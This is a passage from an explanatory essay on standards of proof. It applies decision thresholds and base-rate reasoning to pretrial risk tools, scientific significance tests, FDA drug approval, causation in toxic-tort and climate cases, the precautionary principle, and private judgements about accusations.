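Asking people for their values does not settle which standard to use either. Jellema cites a survey about restraints in psychiatric hospitals. The typical former patient thought one needless restraint was as bad as 141 failures to restrain someone who needed it, while the typical doctor thought one such failure was as bad as seven needless restraints. Under Kaplan's rule, the patients' answer implies a threshold above 99 per cent and the doctors' answer implies one of 12.5 per cent. Each group gave most weight to the error it was more likely to suffer.

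Even when a threshold is agreed, predictions of a rare crime may not meet it. Many American courts use risk assessment tools, which turn facts such as age and past arrests into a score. Suppose that 3 per cent of 10,000 defendants would commit a violent crime if released before trial, and that a tool correctly classifies 80 per cent of those who would and 80 per cent of those who would not.

| | Labelled high-risk | Not labelled high-risk |
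|---|---|---|
| 300 who would be violent | 240 | 60 |
| 9,700 who would not | 1,940 | 7,760 |

The tool labels 2,180 people high-risk, and only 240 of them, or 11 per cent, would be violent. It wrongly labels only one harmless person in five, but there are so many harmless people that the wrong labels outnumber the correct ones by eight to one. The label is still informative, since fewer than 1 per cent of the people without it would be violent, and that could justify closer supervision after release. If the threshold for detention is one half, 11 per cent is far too low, although it would just pass Jellema's first threshold of 10 per cent.

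The invented tool has a likelihood ratio of 4. In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) estimates that real tools have ratios between 2 and 6. At a base rate of 3 per cent, a tool would need a ratio above 32 for its high-risk label to be right more often than wrong. Restating the scores as more accurate percentages does not help, because the ranking of people by risk stays the same. Pollanen proposes that reports to judges state how often the label is correct.

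Pollanen calculates a ratio of 4.3 for COMPAS, a widely used tool, from records in Broward County, Florida. Those records used a broader measure of violent reoffending, with a rate of 17.3 per cent, so the label was right 47 per cent of the time. At a rate of 3 per cent, the same label would be right about 12 per cent of the time.

These rates come from people whom judges released, and the people they detained may be more dangerous. If so, the true rate is higher and the labels are more accurate than the analysis suggests, so Pollanen is wrong to call it conservative for this reason. The labels would probably still not be accurate enough, since even doubling the rate to 6 per cent would require a ratio of about 16. The tools also learn from arrests rather than crimes. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another that is equally violent, its harmless residents will collect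 more of the arrests that raise a score, and high-risk labels will be wrong more often there.

### Whether a new label can avoid the criminal standard

The people who chose these standards argued more often from consistency than from the consequences of error. Lady Arden wanted inquests to match other civil proceedings, the 2011 letter cited the standard used in civil rights cases, and Scottish lawyers heard that nearly every other profession had already changed. Consistency is a reason to treat similar cases alike, but it doesn't show that the standard others use is right. Arguing from consistency can also spread a change without anyone examining it. The Scottish Law Agents' Society fears that a lower standard for advocates will weaken the case for keeping the higher one for solicitors.

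A government could avoid the criminal standard by calling a punishment something else. The label doesn't change the effect on a person who is fined by a regulator or confined in a locked treatment centre. Since *Engel v. the Netherlands* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights has considered how national law classifies the case, the nature of the offence, and the severity of the possible penalty. If the court finds that a charge is really criminal, the accused has the rights of a criminal defendant, even if national law classifies the case differently.

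This test works less well for prevention, where the state can truthfully say it is not punishing anyone. In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court held five to four that Kansas could detain a man indefinitely after he had served his sentence for molesting children, because the detention was civil. Kansas law still required the criminal standard, proof beyond a reasonable doubt, but part of what the state had to prove was that a mental abnormality or personality disorder made him "likely" to offend again.

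Jellema reports that the legal scholar Christopher Slobogin suspects such two-level standards are a "sleight of hand". If "likely" means a probability just above one half, a jury can be sure that a man is likely to do harm and still expect nearly half of the people like him to be harmless. The high standard protects him from a careless estimate of the risk, but still allows him to be detained when that risk is low.

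## Standards of proof in science and regulation

Scientists also have to decide when to treat a claim as established, and many of them use a significance test. Suppose researchers give a new drug to one group of patients and a placebo to another. The null hypothesis is that the drug has no effect. The researchers calculate the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one they observed if the null hypothesis were true. If the p-value is below a cut-off, usually 0.05, they call the result statistically significant and reject the null hypothesis.

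### What a significant result shows

The null hypothesis has a role similar to the presumption of innocence. Rejecting it when it is true is a false positive, or type I error, and failing to reject it when it is false is a false negative, or type II error. Radford (1988), in *Statistical Error and Legal Error*, uses this parallel to analyse legal standards of proof, although many jurists resist the parallel. The online statistics lesson *Evidentiary standards* compares a result that is not significant to an acquittal. The researchers have failed to detect an effect, but there may still be one, especially if the study was small.

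The 0.05 cut-off is a different kind of threshold from a legal standard. A court asks how probable the claim is given the evidence, whereas a p-value is the probability of evidence at least this strong if the claim is false. Reading "p is below 0.05" as "the claim is 95 per cent probable" is the prosecutor's fallacy.

Suppose scientists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and their tests detect 80 per cent of real effects, a rate known as the tests' power.

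| | Significant | Not significant |
|---|---|---|
| 100 true hypotheses | 80 | 20 |
| 900 false hypotheses | 45 | 855 |

Of the 125 significant results, 80 (64 per cent) are correct. A significant result has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.05, or 16, which turns prior odds of 1 to 9 into odds of 16 to 9. If half the hypotheses had been true, 94 per cent of the significant results would be correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 had been true, the figure would be 14 per cent.

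These are averages over all significant results, and a result that barely passes is weaker evidence. In a simple one-sided test with the same error rates, a result exactly at the cut-off is only 2.7 times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, so it would raise the hypothesis's probability from 10 per cent to 23. The calculation also assumes that the researchers chose their analysis in advance. If they try several analyses and report the best one, the false positive rate might be 20 per cent instead of 5, and only 31 per cent of the significant results would be correct.

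### Why some fields use stricter cut-offs

Geneticists looking for the causes of a disease may compare a million genetic variants in people with and without it. With a p-value cut-off of 0.05, about 50,000 variants would pass by chance. Geneticists therefore usually require a p-value below 0.00000005, which is 0.05 divided by a million. If 100 of the variants affect the disease, this stricter cut-off might miss 70 of them, but almost all the variants that pass would be genuine.

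Particle physicists usually claim a discovery only at "five sigma", a result that chance would produce about once in 3.5 million tries. They are this strict because they search in many places at once and have seen some weaker signals disappear when more data arrived. In December 2015, physicists on two experiments at the CERN laboratory near Geneva reported hints of a new particle. Theorists wrote hundreds of papers about it before new data showed the following summer that the hints were a fluke. Physicists can use such a strict cut-off because their machines keep producing data and waiting does little harm.

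A strict significance cut-off protects only against chance. In 2011 physicists at an Italian experiment reported, with six-sigma significance, that neutrinos had travelled faster than light, but a badly connected cable had caused the result.

In 2019 Valentin Amrhein and two colleagues, with the support of more than 800 other scientists, called for an end to dividing results into significant and not significant. They argued that the division makes two similar studies seem to contradict each other if one has a p-value of 0.04 and the other 0.06. This is a good reason for a journal to publish estimates and their uncertainty without a verdict, but a regulator still has to approve or refuse a drug.

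### Whether scientists should weigh the costs of error

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid judging how bad a mistake would be. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought scientists should require much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

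Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists do not need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let other people decide what to do. The same hypothesis may matter to many decisions, and being wrong about it could do more harm in some than in others. A 99 per cent probability that a vaccine contains no live virus might be enough to justify testing it on animals but not giving it to children.

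Rudner had already considered this answer and objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.8 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.8. But reporting 0.8 when the evidence supports 0.78 will rarely do much harm, so the scientist has less need to consider the consequences.

In 2000 Heather Douglas made a stronger objection, arguing that judgements about error enter research long before anyone calculates a probability. One of her examples was a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Different pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. Calling the doubtful slides cancerous makes regulators more likely to overestimate the danger of dioxin, while calling them harmless makes an underestimate more likely. Any probability calculated from the counts therefore already depends on how the pathologists classified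 the doubtful slides.

The pathologists could have reported the doubtful slides separately, so that readers could see the result either way. That works for one choice, but a study may involve dozens, and nobody could follow every combination. Jeffrey's division of labour is still a sensible aim. Where scientists cannot leave a choice to the reader, they can at least say which error their choice makes more likely.

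### A cut-off for each disease

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) commonly uses a one-sided significance level of 0.025, which gives an ineffective drug a 2.5 per cent chance of passing a trial. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat calculated which false-positive rate would do the least harm for each of 25 deadly diseases in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019).

An earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, explains the method. They measure harm on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (death). They set the harm of taking an ineffective drug at 0.07 per patient, based on American data about the side effects of medical treatment. They take the harm of rejecting an effective drug to be the severity of the disease:

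**severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people with the disease)**

They also assume a 50 per cent prior probability that the drug works. The expected harm per patient after the trial is then

**0.5 × 0.07 × false-positive rate + 0.5 × severity × false-negative rate**

They add the harm during the trial, when some participants may take a useless drug and everyone else has to wait for a good one. Finally, they find the combination of trial size and cut-off that makes the total as small as possible. The 2015 version gives these results, among others:

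| Disease | Severity | Best false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

In the 2019 version of their analysis, Isakov and colleagues put the best false-positive rate for drug trials at 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. They conclude that the usual 2.5 per cent is much too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lax for prostate cancer.

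Neither rate is the probability that an approved drug does not work. For pancreatic cancer, the cost ratio is 0.07 to 0.71, or about 1 to 10, so under Kaplan's rule the regulator should approve any drug that is more than 9 per cent likely to work. For prostate cancer, the ratio is 0.07 to 0.05, and the threshold is 58 per cent.

The case for a laxer standard for pancreatic cancer is strong, but 27.9 per cent is probably too high. The model treats rejecting an effective drug as if the drug would have spared each patient the full burden of the disease, although a drug that "works" may add only a few weeks of life. The result also depends on the prior probability that a drug works. If only one in ten of the drugs that reach this stage worked, the best rate for a trial of the same size would fall to between 8 and 9 per cent. A laxer cut-off could itself lower that probability, because companies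 would have more reason to test doubtful drugs.

### One trial or two

Since 1962, American law has required "substantial evidence" that a drug works. The FDA interpreted this as two adequate and well-controlled trials, according to STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*. A 1997 amendment allowed the agency to accept one trial with confirmatory evidence. In February 2026, two senior officials, Prasad and Makary, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one trial with such evidence would be the normal requirement.

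Requiring two trials cuts an ineffective drug's chance of passing from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. The effect on the drugs that reach patients depends on how many of the drugs tested work. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, 100 of them work, and a drug that works has a 90 per cent chance of passing each trial.

| Requirement | Effective drugs that pass | Ineffective drugs that pass | Share that work |
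|---|---|---|---|
| One trial | 90 | 22.5 | 80% |
| Two trials | 81 | 0.6 | 99% |

The second trial keeps out about 22 useless drugs but also rejects 9 good ones and delays the rest. If half of the drugs worked, 97 per cent of those passing a single trial would be effective, and the second trial would add much less. Prasad and Makary think that modern drug development is closer to this situation, because companies now know much more about how a drug acts before they test it on large numbers of patients. They add that two trials offer little protection if both compare the drug with an outdated treatment.

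The officials had left office by June 2026, when the FDA published a draft of the new policy, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). Under the draft, a company with one trial would generally need either strong confirmatory evidence, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease, or highly persuasive results from that trial, supported by earlier research. A second trial may still be necessary if, for example, the first left out many of the people likely to take the drug.

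The draft also allows the significance level to vary. If a drug's prior probability of working is low, a single trial at 0.025 may produce too many false positives, so the FDA may ask for a stricter level. It may accept a less strict one after considering the severity of the disease, the lack of other treatments and the consequences of each error. The agency maintains that every drug must still meet the same legal standard. Justice Dixon took a similar position in *Briginshaw* when he asked for better proof of grave allegations but denied creating a third standard.

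Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests that the policy could mean the agency has to justify any demand for a second trial. In Al-Faruque's *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (2026), former FDA officials were concerned about how the agency had developed and announced the change. The change will mostly affect drugs for common diseases, according to the medical journal AJMC, because the agency already approved many drugs for cancer and rare diseases on one trial.

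The European regulator has accepted single trials since 2001 if the results are exceptionally compelling, with statistical evidence considerably stronger than a p-value of 0.05. Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* reports that the regulator's leaders argued in September 2026 against making one trial a rigid default. The comment period on the American draft closed that month, and the draft was still not final in early December.

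### Prior probabilities in drug trials

In January 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence to give a probability that the drug works. Under the draft, a company that uses substantial earlier evidence may no longer have to show that its trial keeps the false-positive rate below a fixed level, and can instead agree with the regulator on another test of success. *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials* (Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek, JAMA, March 2026) calls this change a major break with the past. The blog post *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) notes that the agreed test may be based on decision theory, so it can account for the harm a wrong decision would do.

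A company may choose a prior that favours its drug. Suppose a trial produces evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. A company that starts with an 80 per cent probability that its drug works will finish with 94 per cent, while a sceptic who starts with 20 per cent will finish with 50. Gelman and colleagues want companies to state the prior clearly and let reviewers see how much it affects the result. Reviewers could then inspect the company's prior, which nobody can do with a juror's. Gelman and colleagues also want both sides to agree in advance on what will count as success.

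### Doubled risk as proof of causation

A trial or survey can show that a chemical causes a disease in some people without showing which ones. Courts need to know whether the chemical caused the disease in the person who is suing. Many have used the rule that the chemical probably caused the illness if it more than doubles the risk.

Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 people develop a disease without exposure to a chemical, and 18 in every 1,000 develop it after exposure. The relative risk is 18/10, or 1.8. Of the 18 exposed people who fall ill, 10 would have done so anyway and the chemical accounts for the other 8. If nothing else distinguishes them, the probability that the chemical caused any one person's illness is 8/18, or 44 per cent. In general,

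**probability of causation = (relative risk − 1) / relative risk**

A relative risk of 2 gives a probability of exactly 50 per cent that the exposure caused the claimant's harm, so the claimant needs a relative risk above 2 to satisfy the balance of probabilities. In 1995 a federal appeals court applied this rule to families who blamed the morning-sickness drug Bendectin for their children's birth defects. The families lost because their experts could not show that the drug had more than doubled the risk.

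The formula can underestimate the probability because it counts only extra cases. A chemical may also bring forward an illness that someone would have developed later. If it did this to 5 of the 10 people who would have fallen ill anyway, it harmed 13 of the 18, or 72 per cent. A survey that counts only how many people fell ill would not show that the chemical had harmed those 5.

The average may also be wrong for the person in court. A claimant with no family history of the disease and unusually heavy exposure may have a strong case even if the group's relative risk is 1.8. Conversely, a published relative risk of 2.2 may come from a small or badly designed study.

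The rule also has an odd effect on incentives. A company whose chemical has a relative risk of 1.8 causes 8 of every 18 cases and pays for none, while a company whose chemical has a relative risk of 2.2 causes 12 of every 22 and pays for all 22. Market-share liability in *Sindell* avoided a similar problem by making each manufacturer pay in proportion to its probable contribution.

The UK Supreme Court considered the doubling rule in 2011 in Sienkiewicz v Greif. Enid Costello, who had worked in the office of a factory that made steel drums, died of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. She had breathed asbestos dust at work and, like everyone in the area, small amounts in the general air. The trial judge found that her work had raised her risk by only 18 per cent, and he dismissed the claim. An 18 per cent increase gives a probability of causation of 0.18/1.18, or about 15 per cent.

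The Supreme Court nevertheless held the company liable. British courts had already made an exception for mesothelioma because scientists cannot identify which fibres caused it. A claimant needs to prove only that the employer wrongly and materially increased the risk, and the court refused to require proof that the risk had doubled. The exception helps people who could never meet the ordinary standard, but under a 2006 Act, a liable employer must pay full damages even if it probably did not cause the death. The judges disagreed about how far statistics could prove causation in other kinds of case.

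American courts also decide whether a jury may hear an expert on causation. Since December 2023, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence has explicitly required the party calling the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements. These include sufficient facts, reliable methods and an opinion that reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. Before the amendment, some judges left doubts about an expert's facts or reasoning to the jury. The amendment does not require the judge to find that the expert's conclusion is probably true.

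### Blaming a heatwave on climate change

Climate scientists use a similar formula for extreme weather. They estimate how often a heatwave of a certain strength would occur with and without human greenhouse gas emissions. If it would occur once in 100 years without them but now occurs once in 20, the relative risk is 5. By the same reasoning, there is an 80 per cent probability that this heatwave would not have happened without the emissions.

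*Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* (Lloyd, Oreskes and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers demand too much proof before they draw such conclusions. Scientists ordinarily require 95 per cent confidence, while a civil court requires more than 50, so a victim of climate damage may lose a case despite having enough evidence to win it. Lloyd and colleagues recommend that the IPCC routinely use the phrase "more likely than not". In *Playing dumb on climate change*, the historian Oreskes had earlier traced scientists' caution to a tradition of placing the burden of proof on anyone who makes a new claim.

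The choice of standard can change what scientists report. Lloyd and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which eleven researchers assessed whether the strongest tropical cyclones had become more intense. Under the conventional standard, they had low confidence that human activity had affected cyclone intensity in any ocean basin. When they asked only what the balance of evidence favoured, ten found an increase in global average intensity since the early 1980s, and eight thought human activity had contributed to it.

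That study reports both answers, which is better than replacing one standard with the other. "More likely than not" covers everything from 51 to 100 per cent, so on its own it would not distinguish a guess from a near certainty. If the researchers can give a probability, a court can apply its own threshold, as Jeffrey proposed. Lloyd and colleagues accept that a lower standard produces more false positives, and they do not claim that either false positives or false negatives are worse.

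Their comparison of 95 per cent with 50 also mixes two quantities. The IPCC's percentages are probabilities that a claim is true, but a 95 per cent significance standard limits how often chance produces a false positive. In the example with 1,000 hypotheses, the claims that passed such a test were only 64 per cent probable, not far above the civil standard. Sense About Science USA's *Climate Change, Statistical Significance, and Science*, a reply to an article by Oreskes, makes the related point that a significance test does not identify the cause of a warm decade.

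Strong evidence that emissions made an event more likely does not show that they doubled its risk. Even if a scientist were 99 per cent sure that the relative risk is between 1.2 and 1.6, a court that uses the doubling rule would find that the event would probably have happened anyway.

Recent cases suggest that the scientific standard is rarely the main obstacle. Lloyd and colleagues themselves report that the attribution studies used in court typically have confidence levels above 90 per cent. In *Juliana v. United States*, young Americans sued the government for supporting fossil fuels. An appeals court accepted their evidence of causation for that stage of the case, but ruled against them in 2020 because it doubted that judges could order a remedy. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case in 2025.

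In May 2025 a German appeal court dismissed a claim by Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer who lives below a glacial lake. He wanted the energy company RWE to pay about 0.5 per cent of the cost of flood protection, matching its share of the world's industrial emissions. The court held that large emitters could in principle be liable for such harm. He lost because the court found only about a 1 per cent chance that a flood would reach his house in the next thirty years.

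Governments do not need a finding of causation to act on the climate. Asterisk's *Merchants of Certainty*, which criticises Oreskes's account of climate denial, argues that the risk alone justifies hedging. On this view, a government can cut emissions for the same reason a homeowner buys fire insurance, without first proving that there will be a fire.

### Precaution and the burden of proof

The precautionary principle applies this reasoning to environmental and health risks in general. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, contains a mild version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This version rejects only an extremely high standard of proof. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists published in 1998, contains a stronger version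 that shifts the burden of proof to whoever proposes an activity.

American law places the burden of proof differently for similar products. A drug company must prove that a new pill is safe and effective before selling it. If a company sells a herbal pill as a dietary supplement, the government generally has to prove that the pill is unsafe before taking it off the market. A lack of studies therefore keeps a new drug from being sold, but not a supplement.

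The burden of proof also affects who produces evidence. An article in Trellis points out that whoever does not bear the burden has an incentive to exaggerate or manufacture doubt. The tobacco industry did this for decades. Moving the burden to manufacturers gives them a reason to pay for research, but it also gives a product's opponents the same incentive to exaggerate doubts about its safety.

The manufacturer may also be unable to prove what the law requires. If 3,000 people take a pill and none of them suffers a particular injury, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. Statisticians get this upper limit, at 95 per cent confidence, by dividing 3 by the number of people. Showing that the risk is below one in a million would take 3 million people with no injuries among them. No number of people is enough to show that the risk is zero, so a rule that required such proof would prohibit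 everything.

Banning something can also be dangerous. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle would rule out every option, because regulation creates risks too. Germany decided to close its nuclear power stations after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the closures led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, mostly because coal plants replaced the lost electricity.

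A cautious regulator can avoid this mistake by comparing the harms on both sides. Page (1983), in *On the Meaning of the Preponderance Test in Judicial Regulation*, gives the example of an anti-nausea drug that may cause birth defects. Ten million women take it, and each gains relief worth $30 more than the drug costs to supply, a total benefit of $300 million. If the drug does cause the defects, it harms 1,000 children at a cost of $1 million each, or $1 billion. Keeping it off the market is better when

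**probability of harm × $1 billion > $300 million**

The threshold is 30 per cent, and Page thinks courts should use it when deciding whether a manufacturer is liable, because their decisions affect which drugs companies will sell in future. A court that required proof on the balance of probabilities would leave the drug on sale at a probability of 40 per cent, when the expected harm is $400 million.

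This is a good rule for a regulator but a poor one for compensating victims. If the drug would harm only 200 children, the total cost would be $200 million, less than the benefit to the other users. Under Page's rule, the manufacturer would owe those children nothing, even if the drug had certainly injured them. A compensation fund can pay them while the drug stays on sale. The United States has had one for childhood vaccines since 1988, funded by a tax on each dose. Families do not have to prove that the vaccine caused an injury if the injury is on the fund's list and began within a set time after vaccination.

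## Standards of proof in everyday judgement

People outside courts and agencies also have to decide what to do about allegations they cannot settle. Suppose £2,000 is missing from a sports club's account and some members suspect the treasurer. The club's committee has to judge how likely it is that he took the money, what to do, and whether to accuse or blame him. Members who fail to separate these questions can argue even when they don't disagree, since "We don't know that he did it" and "We have to protect the money" may both be true.

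### One probability and three decisions

Suppose the committee has heard everything anyone knows so far and puts the probability that he stole the money at 30 per cent. It could require a second signature on every payment, dismiss him, or name him as a thief in the club's newsletter. Kaplan's threshold, R/(1 + R), is the same as

**cost of acting wrongly / (cost of acting wrongly + cost of wrongly not acting)**

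The costs in the table are invented. The last two columns give the expected cost of each choice at 30 per cent.

| Step | Cost of acting wrongly | Cost of wrongly not acting | Threshold | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of not acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require a second signature | 1 | 50 | 2% | 0.7 | 15 |
| Dismiss him | 40 | 40 | 50% | 28 | 12 |
| Accuse him publicly | 200 | 20 | 91% | 140 | 6 |

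Suppose a club's committee thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its treasurer is stealing. It should require a second signature on withdrawals, because this is only a small nuisance to an honest treasurer, and without it a thief could empty the account. But it should not dismiss him or accuse him in the newsletter. A false accusation could ruin an innocent man, and the club could never fully take it back. Keeping quiet about a real thief does less harm, because the club has other ways to protect its money.

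Suppose someone finds a bank record that is ten times as likely if he stole the money as if he did not. The odds of his guilt rise from 3:7 to 30:7, a probability of about 81 per cent. That is enough to dismiss him but still not enough to accuse him.

The decisions also affect one another. Once every payment needs two signatures, a dishonest treasurer can do less damage, so the harm of wrongly keeping him might fall from 40 to 10. The threshold for dismissal would then rise to 40/50, or 80 per cent, and the bank record would only just reach it. Requiring two signatures therefore protects an innocent treasurer's job as well as the club's money. The threshold for this precaution is so low that the club should apply it to every treasurer if more than one in fifty steals, which also avoids singling anyone out.

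### Belief and acceptance

In 1989 L. Jonathan Cohen, the philosopher who devised the Gatecrasher case, distinguished believing a claim from accepting it. Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, quotes his definition of acceptance as a "policy of deeming, positing, or postulating" that something is so and using it as a premise. Belief responds to evidence more or less automatically. A committee member cannot decide to believe the treasurer is honest because it would be kind, but she can decide to reason and act as if he were. Cohen also thought belief comes in degrees, whereas a person either accepts a claim or does not.

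Soter gives the example of a defence lawyer who thinks her client is guilty. She accepts his innocence while she argues the case, but need not accept it at brunch with her friends. Belief doesn't ordinarily vary with the setting like this, and it would be very odd to believe only on Tuesdays that Mercury is the closest planet to the sun.

Soter suggests that acceptance works much like controlling an emotional reaction. The belief remains, but the person stops it from having its usual effects on reasoning and behaviour. If so, acceptance takes effort and can fail. For example, a member who has agreed to treat the treasurer as honest may still find herself checking his receipts twice.

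In *Should a Jury Say What It Believes or What It Accepts?* (1991), Cohen argued that a verdict should state what the jury accepts rather than what it believes. Jurors who hear about a confession that the judge then rules inadmissible may be unable to stop believing it, but they can leave it out of their reasons for the verdict.

The committee can require a second signature without believing or accepting that the treasurer is a thief, just as someone can carry an umbrella without believing that it will rain. But if the club gives theft as the reason in a dismissal letter, it commits itself to treating the theft as a fact. If it prints "He took the money" in its newsletter, it also invites everyone else to treat the theft as a fact.

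Adding "probably" or "there is a 30 per cent chance" would make the article more accurate but not much safer. Readers may repeat the accusation without the qualification, and naming a man as a possible thief does much of the harm by itself. The committee could instead write that money is missing and that it is checking the accounts. Both statements are true whoever took it.

### Whether the stakes affect belief

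Ross's argument for requiring stronger proof before a harsher punishment relied on his view that what someone may reasonably believe depends partly on how serious a mistake would be. His main reason is that beliefs exist largely to guide action. Philosophers who disagree, whose view he calls "intellectualism", think the seriousness of a mistake affects only what a person should do.

Suppose the evidence makes it 85 per cent likely that the treasurer is a thief. On a view like Ross's, a committee member might reasonably believe he is a thief while she discusses his dismissal, then have to give up that belief when the discussion turns to the newsletter, although she has learned nothing new. An intellectualist can say more simply that her belief should stay the same and only the decision has changed.

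In *#BelieveWomen and the Ethics of Belief*, the philosopher Renée Jorgensen Bolinger distinguishes being highly confident of a claim from "belief" in the sense of closing the inquiry and using the claim as a premise. Ross's view is less strange if "belief" has this second sense. People often reopen a question when more depends on it. Someone leaving for work may be satisfied that the back door is locked, but go back and check before a two-week holiday. Belief in this sense is close to what Cohen calls acceptance, so the dispute is partly about which state of mind to call "belief".

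Soter thinks belief should depend only on the evidence, while acceptance can respond to moral and practical reasons. She objects that a threshold for belief that changes with the stakes gives little guidance to someone facing a difficult choice. Her approach also suits the treasurer's case better, because the committee can keep one estimate of the probability and use it for every decision.

The dispute still bears on whether a thought alone can wrong someone. If the stakes affect belief, the treasurer might have a complaint against a member who privately concludes, with 85 per cent confidence, that he is a thief. An intellectualist would say the member has done nothing wrong as long as her confidence matches the evidence and she treats him fairly.

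### What does not carry over from courts

Courts refuse to hear some evidence that a sensible person would use. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in *Scientific Evidence, Legal Evidence, Rational Evidence* (2007). A police commissioner tells a friend in confidence that a certain man runs the city's organised crime. The friend would be foolish to insult the man, because the commissioner is far more likely to say this if it is true than if it is false. But a court would not imprison the man on the commissioner's word.

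Yudkowsky explains that if courts jailed everyone a commissioner named, they might catch many crime bosses at first, but later the real bosses would hide better and commissioners would use the power against people they disliked. He thinks all legal evidence should ideally be good evidence in the ordinary sense, but plenty of good evidence is not legal evidence.

Someone who is only forming an opinion rarely needs such restrictions. But a reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that the commissioner's word is more believable when he has nothing to gain from it. The same is true of rumours in a club. Suppose the prior odds that the treasurer is a thief are 1 to 9, and a rumour of theft is 20 times as probable if he is a thief as if he is honest. The rumour raises the probability of theft from 10 to 69 per cent. If members learn that the committee dismisses people because of rumours, false rumours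 might become five times as common. The likelihood ratio would then fall to 4, and the same rumour would raise the probability to only 31 per cent. An organisation that repeatedly acts on accusations therefore has a reason to limit what it will act on, even if its members may privately take more into account.

Unlike a court, the club's committee can make a provisional decision. It can require two signatures for three months, pay for an audit if the result could change its decision, and reverse the decision if new evidence turns up. But some decisions cannot wait, such as what to tell another club that wants a reference tomorrow.

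This freedom comes with weaker evidence, because nobody cross-examines a person who passes on gossip, and the listener has often heard only one side. Whatever standard of proof they apply, people who have followed a case only through friends or the news should usually be less confident than a jury that heard the witnesses.

### The presumption of innocence outside court

When someone is publicly accused, others often reply that the accused is innocent until proven guilty. Bolinger describes this pattern on Twitter after women accused prominent men of sexual misconduct. She distinguishes the legal presumption of innocence from a much stronger demand that people sometimes make in its name, that everyone should fully believe the accused is innocent until overwhelming evidence shows otherwise.

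A person can respect the legal presumption of innocence and still take an accuser seriously. Suppose a club member applies the presumption by starting with a 5 per cent probability that the treasurer stole the money, and the bookkeeper then says she saw him take it from the cash box. If such a report is 20 times as probable when he stole the money as when he did not, the probability rises to about 51 per cent.

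Someone who answers the bookkeeper with "innocent until proven guilty" seems to mean that her report should make little difference. Bolinger thinks this is why accusers hear the phrase as suggesting that they are lying. She accepts that a speaker can avoid suggesting this by saying that the testimony counts. The phrase is also appropriate when confidence in the accused's guilt is at 51 per cent and someone is about to publish an accusation.

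The slogan "Believe women", which Bolinger defends, also sounds more demanding than she thinks it is. On her account, believing a speaker requires treating the speaker's word as substantial evidence unless there is a specific reason for doubt, and looking into what happened rather than concentrating on whether the speaker is lying. It does not require being convinced of everything the speaker says, so the member could believe both the bookkeeper and the treasurer and end up unsure.

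An accusation and a denial need not cancel out, however. Bolinger, following Georgi Gardiner, points out that an accused person has a reason to deny the accusation whether or not it is true. If every innocent person and nine in ten guilty people would deny it, a denial reduces the odds of guilt by only a tenth.

Bolinger also argues that people are too suspicious of women who report sexual assault. In one survey of nearly nine hundred American police officers, more than half thought that between 10 and 50 per cent of complainants lie. She compares such beliefs with a meta-analysis by Claire Ferguson and John Malouff that found a false reporting rate of about 5 per cent, and infers that an accusation made to the police is reliable about 95 per cent of the time. This inference goes too far because Ferguson and Malouff counted only confirmed false reports and noted that the total would be higher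 if it included unresolved cases. Their figure still does not support officers who assume that most complainants lie.

In *#BelieveWomen and the Presumption of Innocence* (2021), the legal scholar Kimberly Kessler Ferzan rejects Bolinger's account of belief, denying that becoming more confident because of someone's testimony counts as believing that person. Ordinary usage supports her. A woman who asks a friend "Do you believe me?" will not be satisfied to hear that the friend's confidence has risen from 5 per cent to 51. But Bolinger's advice about how to treat testimony would be sound even if "believing" is the wrong word for it.

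Ferzan also thinks people shouldn't look to the legal presumption for guidance in private life. Outside court, people need to know what they owe each other and what to assume when the facts are disputed, and quoting the presumption takes the answers to those questions for granted.

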